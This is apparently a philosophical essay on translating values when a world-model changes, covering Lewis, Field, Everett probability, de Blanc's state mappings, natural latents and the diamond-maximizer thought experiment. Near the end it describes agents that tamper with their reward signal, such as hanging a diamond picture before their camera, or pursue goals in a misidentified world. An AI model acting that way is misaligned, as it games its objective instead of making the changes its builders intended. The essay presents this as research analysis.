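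Yudkowsky replies that the water in the bath is as hot as ever, because the motion *is* the heat. People who say that heat doesn't exist are combining the fact that heat isn't one of the basic ingredients of the universe with the value judgement that only basic ingredients can be valuable. No experiment could show that this judgement is true. Nobody is upset to learn that a sock is just woven threads, because we can easily see how threads make up a sock. This is harder to see with heat, so Yudkowsky suggests deliberately imagining warmth whenever we picture fast particles. We may not yet know how the parts make up happiness or free will, but he thinks we should treat them the same way.

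Consistency doesn't require this. Someone who stopped valuing warmth altogether would have consistent values, and so would someone who valued the motion of particles. Yudkowsky is therefore appealing to people who haven't decided yet, arguing that it wouldn't be very sensible for them to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. This is a good reason not to drop all values that refer to something non-basic, but a weaker reason to keep any particular one, because someone who dropped only warmth would still value friendship, music and everything else they care about. He also admits that his argument could look circular, because it relies on the word "should", whose meaning may itself need rescuing.

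To help with particular values, he suggests asking what you would value if you had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had ever suggested that it was alarming. A child who had always known that heat was moving particles would probably like warm summers as much as anyone.

### Feelings and the theories built on them

The rule is harder to apply to values that people have built into theories. In the eighteenth century, many scientists thought heat was a fluid called caloric. Suppose a man who loved warmth had concluded that caloric made it good. When physicists gave up on caloric, he could have looked for the closest thing to an invisible fluid, which might have been electricity. Yudkowsky thinks the man should go back to the feeling about warmth he had before he adopted the theory, and attach it to the motion of particles. Yudkowsky gives similar advice to someone who thought goodness was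 whatever God wanted and then stopped believing in God.

But people can't always separate a feeling from the theory. Yudkowsky imagines aliens born with the sense that whatever their Hive Queen commands is right, because she knows everything. If they learn that she doesn't, they have no earlier feeling to go back to. They might decide to obey a queen who knows a lot, or try to create one who knows as much as possible.

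In another of his examples, Alice believes in private property, partly because her parents taught her true facts about the economies of East and West Germany. Then she realises that her body constantly exchanges atoms with air that belongs to everyone. She could say that the atoms are hers while they are in her body, and keep the rest of her theory. Or she could start again from her feelings about ownership and reward for effort, and work out what to do with them. Her theory didn't rest on a factual mistake, so she has less reason to start again than the believer in caloric does.

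Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know which theories to keep. People who threw out every moral theory that grew from a false belief might lose some of their best ones. The belief that God created all souls equal, for instance, helped to produce the movement against slavery. But many people's moral theories are confused or cruel, and keeping every theory would preserve the confusion and cruelty too. He suggests that we may have to see where each policy leads and reject the one that horrifies us. He also raises the objection that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified by a future in which people cared so little about a glorious death in battle.

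### Lewis on filling a role

Jack similarly told Dai that there will always be some "loose analog" to fit our values to. Some cases would be awkward, such as whether we should empathise with a fetus, but Jack thought anyone who wanted to keep their values would have to put up with those. He didn't explain how to find the analogue or how loose it could be.

David Lewis had worked out a method for a similar problem in science. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis 1972) introduces it with a story about a detective who gathers everyone in the drawing room and announces that X, Y and Z murdered Mr Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names, so they know only that X is whoever did what X does in the story. If they then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no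 other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum, without deciding anything further.

Lewis thinks scientific terms work in the same way. If $T[t]$ is a theory that introduces the term $t$, we can replace the term with a variable and define it as

$$t=\text{the one } x \text{ such that } T[x].$$

Applied to heat, the method has four steps.

1. List what people believe about heat. Fires give it off, it passes from hotter things to colder ones, it melts ice, and it makes skin feel warm. An eighteenth-century list might add that heat is a fluid that nobody can create or destroy.
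2. Replace "heat" with $x$ throughout, so that the list describes a role without naming what fills it.
3. Look in the new ontology for something that fits the description. The energy of disordered particles fits everything except the claim about the fluid, since we can make more of it by rubbing our hands together.
4. If one candidate fits better than any other, and fits well enough, conclude that it is heat.

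The last step allows for mistakes. If the detective's only error is saying that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, the story isn't strictly true of anyone, but Y is still Peacock. Lewis calls this a near-realisation and says the idea is "hard to analyze, but easy to understand". Researchers have tried to calculate the nearest match when both models are in mathematical form, but everyday concepts are rarely in that form.

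Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, accepts that there is no sharp line between fitting well enough and not fitting. Chemists once thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, and they called one gas "dephlogisticated air". Phlogiston doesn't exist, and Lewis thinks it is indeterminate whether "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen or to nothing. So unless "loose" allows almost anything, Jack was wrong to say that there is always an analogue, because some things people have cared about, such as witches, have none.

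Lewis's method determines what a *word* refers to, but a value may need a different standard of nearness. A related Arbital entry opens with the question of whether you should bring lemonade to someone who asks for orange juice when there isn't any. You probably should if they are thirsty, but not if they are making an orange sauce. Lemonade is equally similar to orange juice in both cases, but the sauce depends on a part of the role that lemonade doesn't fill. A person translating a value should therefore give the most weight to the parts of the role that made them care. This can make the choice easier. For example, a doctor who wanted dephlogisticated air to help a patient breathe should be happy with oxygen, whether or not the old name referred to it.

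### Pain

Lewis developed the method mainly for mental states such as pain. People ordinarily believe that injuries cause pain, that it makes people wince and try to get away from whatever is hurting them, and that toothache is a kind of pain. A few of these beliefs may be wrong, so Lewis requires only that most of them be true. Pain is then whatever state plays the role these beliefs describe, and he expects scientists to find that it is a state of the nervous system.

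This gives the nurse most of what she wants. If pain is whatever plays the pain role, and a certain neural state plays it, then that state is pain, and relieving one is relieving the other. Lewis adds that different neural states might play the role in different species, or even in different people. A physical version of "less pain" might therefore need one clause for humans and another for octopuses, but both would belong in the same utility function because they describe states that play the same role.

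The obvious objection is that pain's role leaves out how pain feels. Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, replies that pain is a feeling, so nobody can consider whether someone is in pain while ignoring what it is like for them. He compares this to trying to consider whether a number is composite while ignoring its factors. In *Reduction of Mind* he discusses Frank Jackson's example of Mary, who learns all of physics in a black-and-white room and then sees colour for the first time. She seems to learn something that physics left out. Lewis thinks she gains the ability to imagine colours, not a new fact about the world.

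Someone who isn't convinced by this has a reason to doubt the translation. If a machine could play the whole pain role and feel nothing, a utility function based on the role would require us to comfort it, leaving creatures that do feel pain somewhat worse off. The person would then need a translation based on the feeling, and would have to find out which physical states involve that feeling without relying on the role alone.

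### When two things fit equally well

Lewis changed his mind about ties. Suppose the detective's story turns out to be as true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard as it is of Green, White and Scarlet. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), he argued that X, Y and Z would then name nobody. Rudolf Carnap's approach implied that they named one of the two groups, without settling which. Lewis thought any choice between the groups would be arbitrary, and that scientists could reasonably hope to avoid such ties. In *Reduction of Mind*, he leans towards saying the names are ambiguous.

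The later view is much better for values. On the earlier view, if a woman wanted something that turned out to exist in two equally good versions, she would have to conclude that it didn't exist.

Even heat involves a choice of this kind. A bath at 40°C has a lower temperature than a cup of tea at 90°C, but it gives off well over a hundred times as much energy as it cools to room temperature. A species that valued "heat" without distinguishing temperature from energy would have to decide whether it preferred the bath or the tea. Yudkowsky mentions a simpler case, in which people have valued the heat of chillies and the heat of fireplaces as one thing. By default they would go on valuing both, though he says learning the difference might change how they feel.

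The best-known tie in the philosophy of science is in Hartry Field's *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973). Isaac Newton's followers believed that an object's momentum is its mass times its velocity. They also believed that its mass is the same for every observer, whereas momentum, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Equivalence of Mass and Energy* explains, depends on how the observer is moving. In Einstein's theory of relativity, no single quantity does both jobs. An object's rest mass, $m$, is the same for every observer, but multiplying it by velocity doesn't give the momentum. Its relativistic mass does give the momentum, but it depends on the object's speed $v$ relative to the observer:

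$$m_{\text{rel}}=\frac{m}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light. Field argues that there is no fact about which of the two quantities Newtonians meant by "mass". As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, the word partially refers to both.

Suppose that a landowner in 1750 set up a trust to preserve as much mass as possible, and never explained why. Centuries later, his trustees can save only one of two blocks of metal. One has a rest mass of 1.1 kilograms and is sitting on the Earth. The other has a rest mass of 1 kilogram and is flying past at 60 per cent of the speed of light. The trustees should save the block on the Earth if they go by rest mass, but the flying block if they go by relativistic mass, which is 1.25 kilograms for that block when measured from the Earth.

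The landowner's judgements can't settle this. At the speed of a fast train, the two quantities differ by about one part in 70 trillion, so the two would have given the same result for everything he ever weighed. Each translation also keeps one of his beliefs about mass and gives up another.

The trustees could try to find out why he cared. If his letters show that he loved matter because God had created it, they should probably use rest mass, since throwing a block doesn't create more matter. If he admired things that are hard to stop, relativistic mass may be better. But he might not have had a reason, and people who are asked why they value something may make up a reason on the spot, like the excuse the man gave for not supporting the malaria charity.

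Elegance could also break the tie. To someone flying alongside the second block, that block has a relativistic mass of 1 kilogram and the one on the Earth has 1.375, so the ranking is reversed. A trustee who uses relativistic mass therefore has to specify whose measurements count, and the landowner gave no hint. Rest mass doesn't require that choice, and physicists have come to prefer it too. Okun (1989) writes in *The Concept of Mass* that the modern language of relativity has only one mass, which doesn't vary with velocity. Physicists' reasons for using the word this way don't bind the trustees, but the trustees can choose the simpler translation here without overriding any judgement the landowner made.

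If the trustees find none of this convincing, they can still act where the two translations agree. For example, a 2-kilogram block at rest ranks above either of the others under both translations. Where the translations disagree, the trustees can choose either option without betraying the landowner's wishes. They could also average the two quantities, but the average would be a third translation that needs its own defence.

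We may have values like the landowner's without knowing it. Field later suggested in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* that future physicists may find distinctions we have missed, so that our own terms are indeterminate in ways we can't yet see. Steve Leeds agrees that terms in earlier theories can be indeterminate but denies that it makes sense to say this of our own. Even if Leeds is right about words, people who hold our values in 300 years could still be in the trustees' position.

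### Chance when every outcome occurs

Chance matters far more than mass to anyone with a utility function, because they rank gambles by weighting each outcome's utility by its probability. In the interpretation of quantum mechanics that the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, the basic laws involve no chance. When a physicist measures whether a particle's spin is up or down, each result occurs in a separate branch of the universe, where a version of the physicist sees it. The theory gives each branch a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Ordinary quantum mechanics uses a formula called the Born rule, which treats these same numbers as the probabilities of the results.

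If Everett was right, either weight plays the role of chance or nothing does. Weight plays part of the role well. If someone makes 100 measurements with equal weights for up and down, the branches with 40 to 60 ups have about 96 per cent of the total weight, much as we would expect 40 to 60 heads from 100 tosses of a coin. But we also believe that when something happens by chance, the other possible outcomes don't happen, whereas on Everett's view they all do. It is also unclear why someone who knows that every outcome will occur should care more about the heavier branches.

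The number of branches is a rival candidate, but weight fits the role much better, so this isn't a tie like the one over mass. If up has a weight of 0.9 and down has 0.1, there are two results, so perhaps a physicist who counts branches should treat them as equally likely. But if each measurement doubled the number of branches, then after many measurements about half the results in most branches would be up, whereas laboratories find up about 90 per cent of the time.

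### Deutsch and Wallace's argument

David Deutsch argued in 1999 that a rational person who accepts Everett's theory must treat its weights as if they were chances. David Wallace defends an improved version of the argument in *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*. A simple bet illustrates the central idea, which is a symmetry.

Suppose up and down have equal weights, and a woman can bet on either one to win a prize. After the measurement, someone erases every record of which way the particle was spinning. Whichever bet she chose, the universe now contains two branches of weight one half, one in which she has the prize and one in which she doesn't. Both bets lead to the same physical state, so if she doesn't care about the erased records, she has no reason to prefer either bet. She must therefore give the two branches equal importance.

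Now suppose that up has a weight of two thirds and down has one third. Someone could make a further measurement in the up branch that splits it into two branches of one third each and doesn't affect anything she cares about. There are now three branches of equal weight, and if she bet on up, she has the prize in two of them. By the first argument, each branch counts equally, so betting on up is worth twice as much as betting on down. With some further rules of rational choice, this implies that she should maximise the weighted average of her utility over all the branches.

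Wallace holds that this kind of decision theory applies only if the woman can be uncertain about what she will see. Greaves, in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, argues that she can't be, because she knows that, for each result, she will have a successor who sees it. Greaves proposes instead that the woman cares about all her future branches, and that the weights measure how much she should care about each one. This "caring measure", as philosophers call it, plays the role of probability in her decisions without requiring her to be ignorant of anything. Greaves accepts that this view makes it less plausible that the woman can ignore how a measurement is carried out, as Deutsch and Wallace assume.

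### Price's objection

The philosopher Huw Price objects to the analogy with ordinary decisions under uncertainty. When someone tosses a coin, only one result is real. But if all the branches are real, a person can care how good and bad lives are distributed among them, just as we care how wealth is distributed among people.

Suppose a woman can choose between a life worth 50 in every branch and a measurement that leads to a life worth 0 in one branch and 100 in another, with equal weights. If she treats weight as chance and adds up value, the second option scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50, and she is indifferent. If she dislikes inequality between branches, she prefers the first option.

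That preference alone doesn't show that she treats weight differently from chance. A cautious person might score each life by the square root of its value. The sure 50 then scores about 7.1 and the measurement scores 5, but the same person would also choose the sure 50 over an ordinary coin toss between 0 and 100. Deutsch and Wallace can accept this way of scoring, because it still takes a weighted average of utilities.

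They can't accommodate someone who cares about the gap itself. Suppose the woman scores each option by taking the weighted average of its branches and subtracting a tenth of the difference between the best and the worst. If we raise the measurement's 100 to 110, it scores 55 − 11 = 44, so she still prefers the sure 50. Now suppose half the total weight has already gone equally to lives worth 0 and 110, and she is choosing only for the other half. If she chooses the sure 50, the average is 52.5 and the gap is still 110, so the score is 52.5 − 11 = 41.5. If she chooses the measurement, the score is 44 as before. She now prefers the measurement, because the gap will exist whatever she does. This breaks the independence axiom, so no utility function on single lives can represent her preferences as a weighted average.

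The symmetry argument doesn't rule her out, because swapping two branches of equal weight, or splitting a branch without changing anyone's life, leaves both the average and the gap the same. To exclude her, Deutsch and Wallace need something like the independence axiom, and branching weakens the usual defence of it. With an ordinary coin, she can ignore what would have happened on tails when deciding what to do on heads, because nobody lives through tails if the coin lands heads. In Everett's universe, someone lives through each result. So I think Price's objection succeeds against the claim that rationality alone requires her to treat weight exactly as she treated chance.

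But her view would be hard to live by, because to know whether a choice would widen the gap between her best and worst branches, she would have to know how well her life is going in branches she can never observe. If nearly everything that could happen to her does happen in some branch, the gap is already about as wide as it can be, and her rule almost always leads to the same choice as the weighted average. A rule based on how much weight lies at each level of well-being, not just on the best and worst branches, could still lead to a different choice.

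Yudkowsky's default favours treating weight as chance. If she was indifferent between 50 and an even chance of 0 or 100 before she heard of Everett, she should stay indifferent unless she finds a reason to change. His test of imagining that she had always known the truth helps less here than it did with heat, because a child who grew up believing in branches might think of them as we do chances, or might feel sorry for the versions of herself who lost.

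Some people do find a reason to change. One online commenter would much rather see half of all branches destroyed for certain than accept a one-in-two chance that every branch in the universe is destroyed. If all that matters is the expected weight of the surviving branches, the two options are equally bad. The commenter's old concept of chance covered both weight and ordinary uncertainty, and they turn out to value the two differently, much as someone might stop valuing the heat of chillies and the heat of a fire in the same way. They don't expect the difference to affect anything they do.

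## Mathematical maps between old and new models of the world

Someone has to judge which candidate in a new ontology comes nearest to filling an old concept's role. If both ontologies are mathematical models, a computer can search for that candidate once someone has defined "nearest". De Blanc suggested a definition for very simple models. He was thinking of an artificial agent whose programmers write its utility function by hand for a model they understand, and that later switches to a better model.

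### Making each model simulate the other

In de Blanc's models, the world is in one of a finite number of states, which the agent can't see directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to its next state, and the agent receives a sensation. A model consists of a table $T^x$ for each action $x$, giving the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a table $A$ giving the probability of each sensation in each state. The possible actions and sensations are the same in every model, because they belong to the agent's body.

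Let a subscript 0 mark the old model and 1 the new one. The utility function $U$ only accepts old states, so de Blanc looks for a map $\varphi$ from new states *to* old ones. The agent can then score a new state by translating it into the old model and looking up the result. Some new states won't match any single old state, so $\varphi$ can spread a new state over several old ones, with weights that add up to 1. The utility of a new state $s'$ is then a weighted average:

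$$(U\circ\varphi)(s')=\sum_{s}\varphi(s\mid s')\,U(s)$$

If $\varphi$ matches a new state 70 per cent with an old state worth 10 and 30 per cent with one worth 0, the new state is worth 7. The weights measure how closely the new state resembles each old one. De Blanc treats them as probabilities, but they aren't chances in the ordinary sense, since the agent no longer believes that any of the old states exist. Averaging over them as if they were is a further choice.

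De Blanc wants $\varphi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so renaming the states should make no difference. If the models have the same structure, $\varphi$ should match each state with its counterpart, and if their structures are nearly the same, it should come close to such a matching. He expects the nearly identical case to matter in practice, because two good models of the same reality should resemble that reality and therefore each other.

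To turn these conditions into a calculation, he adds a second map from old states to new ones. He calls it $\varphi^{-1}$, although it needn't exactly undo $\varphi$. Together, the two maps should allow someone to use the old model to predict what will happen in the new one:

1. Translate the current new state into the old model with $\varphi$.
2. Use the old model to predict the effect of an action.
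3. Translate the prediction back with $\varphi^{-1}$.

The result, $\varphi^{-1}T_0^x\varphi$, should be close to the new model's prediction, $T_1^x$. The new model should be able to simulate the old one in the same way. Corresponding states in the two models should also produce similar sensations, so $A_0\varphi$ should be close to $A_1$, and $A_1\varphi^{-1}$ to $A_0$.

De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written $D$, which is zero when a prediction matches the truth exactly. If the true outcome is certain and the prediction gives it probability $q$, the divergence is $-\ln q$, so it grows as $q$ shrinks. Adding this up over all the starting states, the best maps are those that minimise

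$$\sum_x\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\varphi^{-1}T_0^x\varphi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi T_1^x\varphi^{-1})\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\varphi^{-1}).$$

### A corridor with a fifth cell

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

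De Blanc thinks the agent should obviously still go to the right end. It might conceivably stop one cell short, since the corridor is longer than it expected. His program started from random maps and improved them in small steps until no small change helped. The table shows the best map from ten runs, with the translated utilities for de Blanc's goal and two others.

| New cell | Matching old cell | Goal: right end | Goal: third cell | Goal: one point per step from the left end |
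|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | second | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | second (0.503) or third (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 | 1.495 |
| 4 | third | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | fourth | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The goal of standing at the right end carries over perfectly. The goal of being as far right as possible more or less carries over, since each step to the right is still an improvement, although the two middle steps are now worth only half a point each.

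The goal of standing in the third cell carries over less well. The new third cell gets about half a point and the fourth gets a full point, so the agent goes to the fourth. In the old corridor, the third cell was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. No cell in the new corridor is both, and the map puts the agent one step from the right end. The programmers would have chosen this cell if they wanted the agent within reach of a door at that end, but it is the wrong one if they wanted the agent beside a radiator two steps from the left wall. In that case, the agent could not have discovered the mistake from the tables, because the old model contained neither a door nor a radiator.

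The middle cell is also where the simulation is least accurate. If the agent steps left from there, it moves to the second cell, but a prediction made through the old model gives that outcome a probability of only 35 per cent and gives the left end 51 per cent. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is fair for the old cells, which all come back to themselves at least 85 per cent of the time, but the new middle cell does so only 28 per cent of the time and is more likely to come back as one of its neighbours.

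### What a good prediction can miss

De Blanc's program found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves but that may be worse than some very different map. An agent that stopped at one of these maps might have a different utility function from an agent that searched longer. It seems sensible to keep the map with the best score, although the score only measures how well the models predict each other.

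Even a perfect search could find two maps that tie for best. Reversing both corridors and swapping left with right turns any map into its mirror image, which has the same score. This hardly matters here because the map in the table is almost its own mirror image. But if the best map had matched the middle cell entirely with the old third cell, an equally good map would have matched it entirely with the old second cell. An agent whose goal was the third cell would then give the middle cell a value of 1 under one map and 0 under the other.

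A more general problem is that the score counts all prediction errors equally, whatever is at stake. Imagine a model of a hospital ward with thousands of states. Two of them differ only in whether a quiet patient is in pain or comfortable, and this only affects what he will say if someone asks him. A map that confuses the two states loses very little accuracy, but the difference between them might be most of what his nurse cares about. Someone translating a value by hand could give extra weight to the parts of the role that made them care. De Blanc's score doesn't include such weights. Someone could add them, for example by counting errors about the patient's answers a hundred times, but they would then have to decide what matters before translating, which is part of what the method was supposed to do for them.

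De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it works only for finite-state models and would take too long to compute for large ones. He leaves open what to do when the agent gets new sensors or limbs, when the two models divide time into steps of different lengths, or when a model is continuous. He also suggests finding out how people reinterpret their own values, since an agent meant to serve human values might need to do the same.

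### Concepts that are sure to carry over

De Blanc's program always returns a map, even if no good one exists. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when someone can be sure that a concept will carry over to a new model before knowing what that model will be.

They consider two models that make the same predictions about some observable things but explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities the models use but nobody observes directly. In one example, the observable things are the detailed states of separate regions of a gas that has settled down in a closed container. The latent variable is the temperature, which has two useful properties.

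- Mediation. Once we know the temperature, the details of one region tell us nothing more about another. The temperature accounts for everything they have in common.
- Redundancy. We can work out the temperature from any one region alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable with both properties a natural latent. They prove that a natural latent in the old model is a function of the new model's latent variables, as long as those variables also account for everything the regions have in common. For example, each region contains the information about temperature. In the new model, the regions are connected only through the new latent variables, so these must contain that information too.

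They also prove that, among concepts with the mediation property, only those that also have redundancy come with this guarantee. The new model could use the full details of the first region as its latent variable, because once we know those details, we can't learn anything more about the second region from the first. The old concept carries over to that model only if we can work it out from the first region alone. The same argument applies to the second region, so we must be able to work out the concept from either region alone, which is what redundancy requires.

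This carries values over to the new model, as $\varphi$ does, but without spreading one state over several. If the old concept is $f$ of the new latent variables, then $U\circ f$ is a utility function for the new model. De Blanc mentions an agent that has to keep part of a room at a set temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects. If Wentworth and Lorell's conditions hold, the agent can still keep its goal. Suppose the new model describes an ideal gas by the average kinetic energy per particle, $E$. The temperature is then $f(E)=2E/3k$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, and the agent can aim for the same temperature as before.

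Real concepts will rarely meet the conditions exactly, but the guarantee weakens gradually when mediation or redundancy is only approximate. In another of their examples, Carol tosses a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 tosses. Unless the coin is almost fair, both batches will give the same answer. If she initially considers every possible bias equally likely, the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's answer, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the coin's exact bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's answer.

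### When the guarantee fails

People usually adopt a new model because it predicts something better, so the old and new models usually disagree about some observations. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about the observations that the concept helps to explain. For example, Newton's and Einstein's theories give almost the same predictions for trains but very different ones for particles near the speed of light.

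However, it may not be enough for two agents' predictions to be almost the same. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust to Tiny Mixtures* describes a communication channel that takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. One agent is nearly certain that the output copies the input, while another is nearly certain that the channel is broken and the output is random. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is tiny compared with the length of the message. But the first agent has a natural latent containing the whole message, while the second has one containing no information.

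A commenter asks whether this is a fault. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, and perhaps it should. The two agents expect very different things from the channel, so there is no obvious reason for their concepts to match. But this reply doesn't help someone who wants to keep a value, because a little evidence can still leave them with a new model in which their old concept has no counterpart.

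Another limitation is that a natural latent may not exist. For an exact one, each part of the evidence has to reveal some common fact with certainty, and the parts have to be unrelated once we know that fact. The heights of two sisters are related because they share genes and a childhood, but we can't work out what they share from either height alone. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting cases to be approximate.

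Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is a newer attempt at a similar result. According to *Elementary Condensation* (2026), it implies that there is a right answer to which concepts are in some data, and that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on it. *Condensation and Relevance* points out that the theory also assumes the agents agree about a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments.

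### Would pain or persons qualify?

Temperature is easy to recover from many separate parts of the world, but many things people value aren't. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* gives the example of someone else's inner experience of happiness, which we care about but can't observe. Similarly, if a man hides his backache, his wife can't detect the pain from his face, so she lacks redundant evidence of it.

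Evidence collected over a longer time might do better. Wentworth and Lorell recommend combining many small observations into two large batches. If a doctor has a year's diary of how the man slept, moved and worked, either the odd-numbered days or the even-numbered days alone would probably reveal severe chronic pain. The first part of Wentworth and Lorell's proof only requires the old concept to have redundancy, so his chronic pain could carry over to any new model that explains how the two halves are related, even though the halves also share things the pain doesn't account for, such as his job and his temper. This argument wouldn't apply to a twinge that he felt once and never mentioned.

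Even if the concept carries over, a person can't use the theorem to work out whether they care about the feeling of pain or the role it plays. If the two always occur together in the evidence, a variable that tracks one contains the same information as a variable that tracks the other.

The concept of a person works well under ordinary conditions. A woman can tell which of her friends is visiting from a face, a voice or a fingerprint alone, and once she knows who it is, she can learn little more about the voice from the fingerprint. But if people could make perfect copies of themselves, all three would fit the original and the copy equally well, and she couldn't use any of them to tell which one was visiting. Dai expected people's everyday models to fail in this kind of future, and redundancy would fail in it too.

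*An Ontology of Representations* also questions whether capable AI systems will all arrive at the same objective concepts. It argues that the pressures that shape a system's concepts depend on the scale at which it observes the world. Current systems may be converging on a picture of the human-sized world that comes from our instruments and theories. If so, they may share some of our concepts without this showing that a mind that observed the world very differently would still use them.

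### Weighted sums of features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study translation for people who rate AI systems' behaviour and may misjudge it. They cite an early experiment in which raters watching a video sometimes thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If we know what the raters believed they saw, we can work out that they like grasping, not hovering.

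In their framework, an ontology is a list of features and a rule for how strongly each feature is present in any possible course of events. The value of a course of events is the sum of its feature strengths, each multiplied by how much the person likes that feature. In one of their examples, a child scores stories per unit of each feature, giving 2 points for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness, −2 for rule-breaking and −1 for moral lessons. A story with 3 units of scariness and 1 of moral lessons is worth 2 points to her.

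A linear ontology translation is a table $\Psi$ that expresses every old feature as a weighted sum of new ones, in every possible course of events. If $\lambda_0$ lists the old feature strengths and $\lambda_1$ the new ones, then $\lambda_0=\Psi\lambda_1$. The values translate in the other direction. If $R_0$ lists what each old feature is worth, each new feature is worth

$$R_1=\Psi^{\mathsf T}R_0,$$

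where $\Psi^{\mathsf T}$ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped.

Suppose a new model of stories counts monsters and dark nights instead of scariness, and a story's scariness is always 2 units for each monster plus 1 for each dark night. The child gives 1 point per unit of scariness, so in the new model she gives 2 points per monster and 1 per dark night, and every story keeps its old score.

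This works only if the old feature is a weighted sum of the new ones. If monsters and dark nights are scary only together, no pair of weights will work. Adding a feature for monsters that appear at night would fix this, so a new ontology with more features is more likely to contain the old one. The weights may also not be unique. If every story had exactly as many monsters as dark nights, 2 points for a monster and 1 for a night would give the same scores as 3 for a monster and none for a night. The two sets of weights would then give different scores to a new story with a monster in daylight.

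Lang and Forré add a condition for people who make mistakes. If the same table also turns beliefs stated in the new features into the person's own beliefs, the new model can represent both what the person values and how they will rate what they see. Even then, the ratings may not be enough to work out the values. In one example, a programmer never notices the security holes in the code he rates, so his ratings are equally consistent with a utility function that rewards security holes and one that penalises them. Adding code with a hole he does notice removes the ambiguity.

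They also point out that a trivial ontology always works. Its only feature is goodness, and the strength of that feature in any course of events is how good the person thinks that course is. We would need to know the person's values already to use this ontology, so a useful one has to contain features that are easier to identify than the values. Lang and Forré hope that large AI models could supply such features, because researchers have found linear maps from the internal activity of language models to features that people can recognise.

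### Finding the diamonds

A thought experiment shows what can go wrong if nobody can find the old concept in the new model. Suppose that programmers want a machine with unlimited computing power to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal looks easy to define, since a carbon atom is part of a diamond if it is bonded to four other carbon atoms. The programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. In the machine's model, carbon atoms are therefore basic objects of type 6, and the machine's utility function counts those bonded to four others of the same type.

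The real universe has no basic carbon atoms. If the machine can only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms, it still has to explain the results of quantum experiments. Its simplest explanation might be that an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the machine's camera. The machine would then try to produce diamonds in the imaginary world outside that computer and ignore the ones we can dig up. It would behave just like a machine that valued diamonds only if they were made of basic carbon atoms.

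Letting the machine consider every kind of model doesn't solve the problem. If its model of the world is a program that predicts what its camera will show, there is no general rule for finding diamonds inside it. De Blanc's method requires knowing the new model's states, and Lang and Forré's requires knowing its features. Researchers use the term "ontology identification" for the task of finding, in an unfamiliar model, the things a goal refers to. An agent could face this problem long before it discovered any new physics, because it had found a more efficient way to represent the same objects.

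The common-sense solution is to define a carbon atom as one with six protons in its nucleus. Most carbon atoms also have six neutrons, but some have eight. This heavier carbon forms the same bonds, so a method based on structure would probably count it as carbon. It is also radioactive, and half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, which would matter to someone who wanted diamonds to last forever. The old definition doesn't mention neutrons, so choosing a new one means deciding whether they matter, which nobody had considered before. People face a similar question when they learn that chimpanzees have many, but not all, of the mental abilities they value in humans.

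### Valuing perceptions instead

An agent could avoid all this by valuing only its own perceptions. The list of things it might see and hear stays the same when its model of the world changes, so a utility function defined on that list never needs translating. De Blanc gives the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which tries to maximise the numbers it receives through its reward channel.

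De Blanc objects that people who build an agent want it to change the world, and a reward signal only stands in for those changes. The agent may find it easier to interfere with whatever produces the signal than to make the changes. A machine that valued pictures of diamonds could hang one in front of its camera. *The Pointers Problem* gives an example that involves no interference. An AI system shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks which is better. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country, outside the pictures. The person ranks the worlds about equally, although they would much prefer the one without the genocide.

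The same objection applies to people. If the wife of the man with the hidden backache adopted a utility function based on what she sees and hears, she would replace her value with a different one. De Blanc accepts that humans and other animals rely partly, but not entirely, on something like a reward signal. Someone who cared only about their own experiences would lose less. But even they would have to separate the feeling of a warm bath from the signals in their skin, because those signals could be the same on a day when they were too worried to enjoy the bath.

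The list of possible perceptions isn't completely fixed either. A deaf man who gets a hearing implant gains perceptions that his old utility function doesn't cover. If it assigned value only to what he could see and feel, he would have to decide how much to value music.

### Valuing propositions instead

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues against the assumption that utility must be a function of complete physical states of the world. On that assumption, if the world is made of quarks and someone values beauty, their utility function has to compute beauty from an arrangement of quarks, and it has to change whenever physicists discover that the world is made of something else. Demski would start from what the agent can think about. Tables and quarks then have equal standing, because the agent infers both from experience.

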